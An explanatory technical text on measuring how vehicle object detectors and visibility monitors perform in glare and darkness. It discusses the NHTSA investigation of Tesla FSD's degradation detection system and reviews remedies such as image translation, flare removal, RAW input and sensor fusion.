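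The total depends on what the car does while it waits. If it slows by 2 m/s² as soon as it warns the driver, it covers 109 metres in the five seconds instead of 125 and ends them at 17 metres per second. Hard braking from that speed takes 21 metres, so the total falls to 130 metres. But a car that slows down after every false alarm annoys its driver and may surprise the traffic behind it.

An average warning time can hide late alarms. If half the warnings come eight seconds before a failure and half come one second before, the average is 4.5 seconds, but a driver who needs four seconds would get half the warnings too late. The share of failures with at least the required warning time is a better measure, provided that failures without an alarm count as having zero warning time.

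### The US investigation of Tesla's monitor

There is little public evidence on how monitors perform in ordinary traffic, and official track tests leave out low sun. The most detailed public case concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, which the driver must supervise.

On 17 October 2024, the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions reduced visibility. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

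On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which now covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency must take this step before it can press for a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which cites Reuters, although a manufacturer can recall its cars at any time. NHTSA's summary closing the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal, but not how many involved glare. The opening summary for EA26002, which has the same title, adds six recent incidents that may be related and still need analysis by the agency.

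In 2024 the case focused on FSD's alleged failure to react properly to poor visibility, but by 2026 it focused on the alleged failure of Tesla's "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor, to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this monitor when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. It started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from seven months earlier. In March 2026 NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla released the update or which cars had it.

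The documents combine observations with suspicions and with claims by Tesla:

| Statement | Who makes it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| In the crashes reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn until immediately before the crash | NHTSA | Finding from its review so far, not a ruling that the cars have a defect |
| In further crashes in similar conditions, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it | NHTSA, from Tesla's answers | Finding, but the number of crashes is not given |
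| The monitor fails to detect poor visibility or warn properly, even after the update | NHTSA | Allegation under investigation |
| Gaps in Tesla's data may have left some crashes unreported | NHTSA | The agency's belief, based on limitations that Tesla described |
| The update may have affected three of the nine crashes | Tesla, as reported by NHTSA | The company's own analysis, without published evidence |

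"May have affected" is a weak claim, because it could mean only that the driver would have received a warning a little earlier. Even if the update had prevented all three crashes, six would remain.

The monitor's sensitivity also can't be calculated from nine crashes. They are in the investigation because something went wrong, and the documents do not include a count of the times when FSD encountered glare and warned the driver early enough. If there were 90 such occasions, the monitor would have worked in at least 90 of 99 cases, and if there were 9,000, in at least 9,000 of 9,009. A crash review can show how a monitor fails, but measuring how often it fails requires data from ordinary drives.

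#### What the regulator wants measured

NHTSA asked for much of the missing information on 2 July 2026. Several of the 24 numbered requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) correspond to the three quantities needed to score a monitor.

The letter requires Tesla to report the true and false positives and negatives for two versions of the monitor, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", along with their alarm limits. These results show how often each version misses a failure or raises a false alarm. Tesla must also state how many examples of fog, glare and dust its training, validation and test data contain. Without these counts, readers could not tell whether a high overall score came from a test with hardly any glare.

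Another request concerns changes since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they also changed the number of correct or missed detections. A higher alarm threshold reduces false braking but can also suppress warnings that the driver needs.

For warning time, NHTSA requires Tesla to report three intervals: from when an obscurity first comes into view until the system recognises it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert until FSD disengages. Suppose these take 0.6, 0.4 and 2 seconds. The monitor then meets the one-second detection time in the earlier example, but a driver who needs four seconds after the alert is not ready until two seconds after FSD disengages. At 25 metres per second, the car travels 50 metres in those two seconds.

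In its reply to the letter, Tesla must also give the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If the detection distance in glare were 60 metres, a car travelling at 25 metres per second would have 2.4 seconds before reaching a stopped vehicle, and braking would take 45 of the 60 metres. For each crash, Tesla must report the time between the last visibility alert and the impact.

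A warning also has to get the driver's attention. NHTSA wants to know why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and wants to see any tests of how this affected drivers. It does not allege that the change caused a crash.

The letter asks for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not for mileage in glare. The answers could therefore provide the monitor's sensitivity on Tesla's test data, but not the share of its alarms on the road that are correct.

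#### Tesla's position

Tesla says it has largely solved glare in the camera itself. In public statements, including an April 2025 earnings call, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's summary of the claim, eliminates the degradation glare causes. If the term means that the network receives RAW sensor data, any detail lost to saturation would still be missing. NHTSA has asked for a technical description of the capability, the test results in poor visibility, and a list of the cars and software versions that have it.

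The evidence Tesla has already supplied is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to withhold marked parts of a presentation on photon counting, arguing that their release would cause substantial competitive harm. In an earlier *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), it asked for the same protection for parts of its first answers. Confidentiality is common in such cases and doesn't suggest that the results are bad, but it means outsiders can't check the claim.

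Tesla says on its website that FSD requires active supervision, but its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. NHTSA quotes both statements and asks whether they match what the system can do.

In Rev's transcript of the April 2025 call, *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), a company speaker says that Tesla's test cars in Austin could go many days without a critical intervention, which made it hard to tell whether the software was getting better or worse. He was talking about the planned robotaxi service, but rare failures are at least as hard to measure for glare, which is present in only a small part of driving.

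#### Status since August 2026

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include requests about photon counting, the details of each crash and the changes meant to reduce false braking. Answers on the warning intervals, the detection distances and the monitor's error counts were still due on 12 August.

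*Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, October 2026) describes the investigation as ongoing. No recall, closure or set of answers with the requested measurements is publicly known.

The article also reports a crash on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove through a closed section of motorway in California and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active at impact or that poor visibility played a part, so the crash can't yet be counted as a failure of the monitor.

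## Testing whether a remedy works

A developer whose detector fails in low sun or darkness can retrain it, process its images first or give it a better sensor. To find out whether the change helps, the developer runs the old and the changed system on the same reserved sets. One set shows the light that the remedy targets, one shows ordinary light, and one shows a condition the remedy wasn't built for. These invented results are for a glare remedy:

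| Reserved set | Recall, old system | Recall, changed system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun ahead | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| Ordinary daylight | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| Unlit road at night | 0.75 | 0.66 | −0.09 |

Suppose a remedy raises the share of objects detected by 0.10 in low sun but lowers it by 0.02 in other daylight. If *w* is the share of daytime objects in low sun, the changed system finds more objects by day only when *w* · 0.10 exceeds (1 − *w*) · 0.02, so *w* must be above one sixth. On a road where 1% of daytime objects are in low sun, it finds fewer. It may still be the better choice if misses in glare cause the worst crashes, but a test in glare alone would not have shown the loss in other daylight.

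Each system needs its own operating threshold because a remedy often changes the scale of the scores. The developer can set both thresholds on ordinary validation images by the same rule, such as one false alarm per ten images, and then keep them fixed.

Each version also needs several training runs. If recall varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two single runs has a 95% margin of about 0.055. With five runs of each version, the margin for the difference between the averages is about 0.03. The old system should also have the same training time and network size as the new one, because a difference in either may explain the gain.

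Any delay a remedy adds is a drawback in every kind of light. At 25 metres per second, a car travels a metre in 40 milliseconds. A test should measure the delay from camera exposure to final bounding box on the car's own computer, and report the slowest frames as well as the average.

A remedy can raise a detector's score by recovering information that the old system lost, or by helping the detector use the information that remains. It can also raise the score merely by fitting the detector to the test images, as in AegisBench, where extra training on simulated darkness greatly improved the score on simulated images but hardly changed the result on real night images.

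### When the target light enters training

A night test set measures how well a detector trained on daytime images works in unfamiliar light. If the developer then trains it on other night images from the same cameras and towns, its score on the test set is still a fair estimate for similar nights, but no longer shows how well it works in light that is missing from the training images. Testing that requires another lighting condition that has been kept out of training. The same applies to training on images with glare.

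Unlabelled images have this effect too. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, trained a detector on labelled day and night images from BDD100K and on unlabelled images from dawn and dusk. A slowly updated copy of the detector draws boxes on the unlabelled images, and the detector learns from the most confident ones. The training also uses depth maps, which another network estimates from the images, and learned text descriptions of the classes.

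The detector reached an mAP@0.5 of 53.7 at dawn and dusk. The size of the gain depends on the baseline. It is 17.6 points over a detector trained on the labelled day and night images, which scored 36.1, but 10.9 points over one trained on the day images alone, which scored 42.8. A version without the depth maps and text scored 47.7, so those two parts together added 6.0 points. The detector doesn't need the depth maps after training, and the delay grew only from 42.2 to 42.4 milliseconds.

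Lee and colleagues also tested in conditions left out of training. They trained on clear days and clear nights, then tested in daytime fog, rain at dusk and rain at night. The average score was 34.4, 1.7 points above the best competing method. The lead in the earlier dawn and dusk test was 5.8 points, but that test had different competitors and is not evidence about unfamiliar conditions.

A team can also reserve the extremes of its own image collection for testing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adversarial Augmentation Policies for Robust Garlic Seedling Detection*, photographed garlic fields from a ground vehicle and held out the darkest 10% and the brightest 10% of the images. Because such a test may overemphasise extreme light, they built a second test set with equal numbers of dark, medium and bright images. Their remedy is a second network that alters the training images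 to make them as hard as possible for the detector without destroying their structure. This network is used only in training, so it adds no delay when the detector runs. The detector's AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 rose by 0.9 points to 91.6, but this was only 0.2 points above the best earlier method, a gap that could easily come from the choice of random seed.

### Turning day images into night images for training

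A network that translates labelled day images into night images can supply images for training as well as testing, so nobody has to label night scenes to train the detector. Translation can't recover anything that a real night image has lost, so at best the detector learns to use the lamps, outlines and reflections that remain.

The translator is trained to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real night images. Real night images contain many lamps, so adding lamps makes a translated image more convincing. But an added traffic light has no bounding box, so the detector learns to treat it as background. Suppose the translated images contain 500 labelled traffic lights and 1,500 added ones that look the same. A detector that learns these proportions gives such a light a score of about 0.25, so it is discarded at an operating threshold of 0.5.

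Li and colleagues measured the damage by training a detector on both real day images and translated images, then testing it on real night images. They scored the detector with COCO-style AP.

| Training images | All classes | Cars | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real day | 13.75 | 25.21 | 8.28 |
| Real day and CycleGAN night | 13.16 | 26.08 | 4.60 |
| Real day and night from their translator | 17.40 | 30.01 | 8.55 |
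| Real night | 17.86 | 32.59 | 11.93 |

CycleGAN, a widely used translator, slightly raised the score for cars but nearly halved it for traffic lights. Of the ten earlier translators in the comparison, five lowered the overall score, and all ten lowered the score for traffic lights.

Li and colleagues' translator has a discriminator that also outlines objects. Training penalises anything outside the original boxes that resembles a labelled class, treating it as invented. A second penalty pushes the features of these invented objects away from the average features of real night objects. The overall score was 14.11 without the penalties, 15.55 with one of them and 16.43 with the other. Both were needed for the traffic-light score to exceed that from training on day images.

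However, the discriminator learns to outline objects from real night images that already have boxes, and a team with such images could train its detector on them directly. The most important comparison is therefore with a detector trained on real day and night images together, which the table lacks. In Pavlitska and colleagues' tests, training on both always beat training on night images alone.

The translator also learned what night looks like from the same collection that supplied the test images. Some of the gain may come from matching BDD100K's cameras and streets, and night images from another collection would show how much. For this experiment, the paper reports no daytime score or repeated runs. The gain over the best earlier translator is 2.3 points, or 15%, although the paper's text gives 13.1%.

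### Removing flare before detection

Another approach is to repair each image before detection, without changing the detector. *PaniCar*, the study of flashing emergency lights, tested four published flare-removal methods on videos of emergency vehicles. The table gives the average detection confidence for the vehicles and the delay each method added on one graphics card.

| Treatment | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 | Added delay |
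|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.50 | |
| HTNN | 0.59 | 0.49 | 19 ms |
| Flare7K | 0.57 | 0.30 | 70 ms |
| Flare7K++ | 0.57 | 0.51 | 70 ms |
| ILFR | 0.44 | 0.50 | 167 ms |

Confidence fell in six of the eight combinations and rose in only one, by 0.01, although these methods improve the usual measures of picture quality. A car travelling at 25 metres per second covers more than 4 metres during the longest delay.

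The researchers then built their own remedy from a faster flare remover, which takes 5 milliseconds, and a detector that they trained further on night images with artificial flashing lights. For Faster R-CNN, the flare remover alone left the average at 0.63, the training alone raised it to 0.80, and both together gave 0.81, so nearly all the gain came from the training. For YOLOv3, the flare remover alone gave 0.48, the training alone gave 0.54, and both together gave 0.71, so the combination did much better than either part alone.

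Confidence is a poor measure of such a remedy. After the extra training, the share of YOLOv3's detections with confidence above 0.5 rose from 51% to 89%, but the share above 0.7 fell from 33% to 1%. The remedy appears to help at one threshold and hurt at the other because training changed the scale of the scores. Measuring recall and false alarms, with a threshold chosen separately for each version of the detector, would show whether the training helped. In addition, the flare remover was trained on about 1,000 images from the YouTube collection that also supplied the test videos, so *PaniCar* tested it on images similar to those it had learned from.

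### Why a better-looking image can be worse

Processing an image can't add information about the scene. If *X* is the image, *Y* the correct boxes and *f* the processing, information theory gives

*I*(*Y*; *f*(*X*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about the other. A repair network can fill a white patch with a plausible road, but this is a guess based on its training images, and a car may be standing there. Processing helps only if it puts the remaining information into a form that the detector uses better.

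Restoring an image so that it looks better to people can easily make a detector perform worse. People judge a picture largely by its overall brightness, colour and smoothness, while a detector may depend on a few pixels of contrast around a distant object. Noise reduction can remove that contrast along with the noise. Restoration also leaves artefacts that were absent from the detector's training images.

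*ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows a street scene in which the camera's finished image has better colours and sharper edges than the alternatives. A detector using that image missed most of the small objects, such as traffic lights, while most detectors using the sensor's RAW data found the majority. Two published processing programs brightened the scene and helped detection in its dark parts, but they also led the detector to label trees as traffic cones. This is a single picture, but the two programs also did worse than RAW data in tests on 430 real low-light photographs. A detector trained on RAW data had an mAP of 58.5, compared with 54.4 and 57.1 for detectors using the programs' output. The camera's own images gave 59.4, so processing doesn't always reduce accuracy.

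### A detector as its own reference

Some glare removal follows the physics of the lens instead of learning from pictures. Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, treat glare as a fixed pattern that spreads light from every bright point over the rest of the image:

*g*(*r*) = *p*₁ · *δ*(*r*) + *p*₂ · exp(−*p*₃ · *r*^*p*₄)

Here *r* is the distance from the point in pixels, and *δ* is the light that arrives in the right place. The team fits the four values *p* to photographs of a tiny lamp. A program can then use the fitted pattern to calculate the stray light and remove it.

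The program needs the lamp's true brightness, which a saturated sensor doesn't record, so the method estimates it from dark parts of the image. Suppose the sensor's ceiling is 4,095 and a doorway that should read almost 0 reads 40. If the pattern sends 0.1% of the lamp's light to that spot, the lamp's brightness must be about 40,000. A program that used the recorded 4,095 would remove only 4 of the 40 units. The correction makes better use of the information left in the image by restoring contrast around the lamp as far as the noise allows, but it can't recover an object behind the saturated patch.

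The team tested the method on photographs of a model tunnel scene taken at many exposures. They got the reference boxes by running the detector YOLOv5 on the same scene in even light. For each image, they combined the detected boxes into one area and the reference boxes into another, then calculated the IoU of the two areas.

Comparing the detector's output in glare, after treatment, with its output on the same scene in even light measures how closely the treatment restores the even-light output. Nothing moves between the pictures, so only the light and the treatment can cause a difference. The comparison doesn't measure how many of the objects the detector finds. Suppose the scene has ten cars of equal size, and in even light the detector finds eight and draws one false box. A treatment that reproduces those nine boxes in glare scores 1.00. A treatment that lets the detector find all ten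 cars without a false box scores 8/11, or 0.73, because only eight of the eleven distinct boxes appear in both outputs.

Combining the areas also lets large objects dominate the score. If a bus covers 60,000 pixels and ten pedestrians cover 1,000 each, a detector that finds only the bus scores 60,000/70,000, or 0.86. The measure ignores class labels as well. Both faults would take little work to correct, since one person could label the even-light picture by hand and reuse those boxes for every exposure.

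Alam and colleagues also report a 5.15% improvement in object detection on real night images taken from a car, but they note that this collection is small and contains little glare. They list detections by class for a few selected images, where their treatment raised the number of detections from 15 to 17 and the average confidence from 60.5% to 70.7%. That average covers six classes and counts a class without detections as zero, so one new street sign with a confidence of 37.5% accounts for 6 of the 10 points. A system with an operating threshold of 0.5 would discard that sign. The list also doesn't show which detections are correct. With a sharpening filter, for example, the detector reported three buses with an average confidence of 82%, compared with one bus in the untreated images.

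### RAW data and high dynamic range

RAW data keeps fine steps of brightness that the finished image loses, though it can't restore what the sensor never recorded. In the brightest tenth of the range, a 12-bit RAW file has about 410 levels, while an 8-bit image with a typical tone curve has 12. In the darkest hundredth, the counts are 41 and 31, so finer steps alone should help more in bright areas than in shadows. Wang and colleagues point out that RAW data also helps because the green pixels tend to saturate first, and the red ones may still show an object's edges.

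One remedy replaces the detector's first layer with a layer that estimates each region's brightness and weights the colour channels accordingly. It was tested with the detector Cascade R-CNN on AODRaw, a collection of RAW photographs taken in several kinds of light and weather.

| Input | All images | Normal light | Low light | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished images | 18.4 | 21.0 | 16.1 | 40.8 |
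| RAW, ordinary first layer | 18.1 | 20.6 | 16.7 | 40.8 |
| RAW, new first layer | 23.3 | 26.7 | 20.9 | 38.1 |

With RAW data as input, the new layer raised the low-light score by 4.2 points and the normal-light score by 6.1. The gap between them grew from 3.9 to 5.8 points, so the detector improved overall but did not become less sensitive to darkness. From the low-light scores alone, the layer would have looked like a remedy for darkness.

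It is uncertain how much of the gain over finished images comes from RAW data, because no row gives finished images a similar new layer. Simply switching from finished images to RAW lowered the score by 0.3 points here and raised it by 3.9 points with another detector, Deformable DETR. But in each of these pairs, Wang and colleagues trained one detector and took the other score from an earlier paper, so differences in training may explain part of the change. Testing Tesla's photon-counting claim would require a comparison in which only the input differs.

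High-dynamic-range cameras record light that an ordinary exposure loses. Adding an exposure 16 times shorter extends the range by 24 dB, for example from 66 dB to 90 dB. If the camera takes the exposures in turn, a moving cyclist is in a different place in each, and combining them may produce a double outline. The test set therefore needs moving objects. It also needs new recordings, because old images lack the extra light. The simplest method is to mount the old and new cameras side by side and label every object visible in either camera's images or to a person on site.

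### Adding radar or a thermal camera

A separate sensor can supply information that never reached the camera. A thermal camera records the heat radiation that surfaces give off, so it needs no lamp, and headlights hardly disturb it. A surface at 30 °C radiates about 31% more than one at 10 °C, which makes a pedestrian stand out on a cool night. Against a road at 30 °C, the same pedestrian may be almost invisible to it. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so a thermal camera can't be mounted behind the windscreen.

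Radar sends out radio waves and measures distance and speed from the echoes, in any light, but it captures little detail. With an angular resolution of 1°, two objects 60 metres away can merge into one echo if they are less than about a metre apart. Many car radars also suppress echoes from stationary objects, because bridges and signs would otherwise trigger the brakes. *PaniCar* lists 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles, and describes why the built-in radar did not detect them as an open question.

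The test should report the camera alone, the new sensor alone and the combination on the same objects. Suppose the camera misses 40% of objects in glare and the radar misses 20%. If the misses are independent and the system accepts a detection from either sensor, it misses 8%. If the camera also misses every object the radar misses, perhaps because those objects are small and far away, the system still misses 20%. Accepting a detection from either sensor also combines their false alarms. Requiring both to agree removes many false alarms but limits recall to at most 60%, the same as the camera alone.

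Many systems use a neural network to combine the sensors. If the camera was reliable in nearly all the training images, the network may learn to rely on it and ignore a correct radar echo when glare blinds the camera. Testers can detect this by covering each sensor in turn. The LLVIP dataset makes infrared sensors look better than they are, because its labeled boxes come from its infrared images and a person too faint in infrared has no box.
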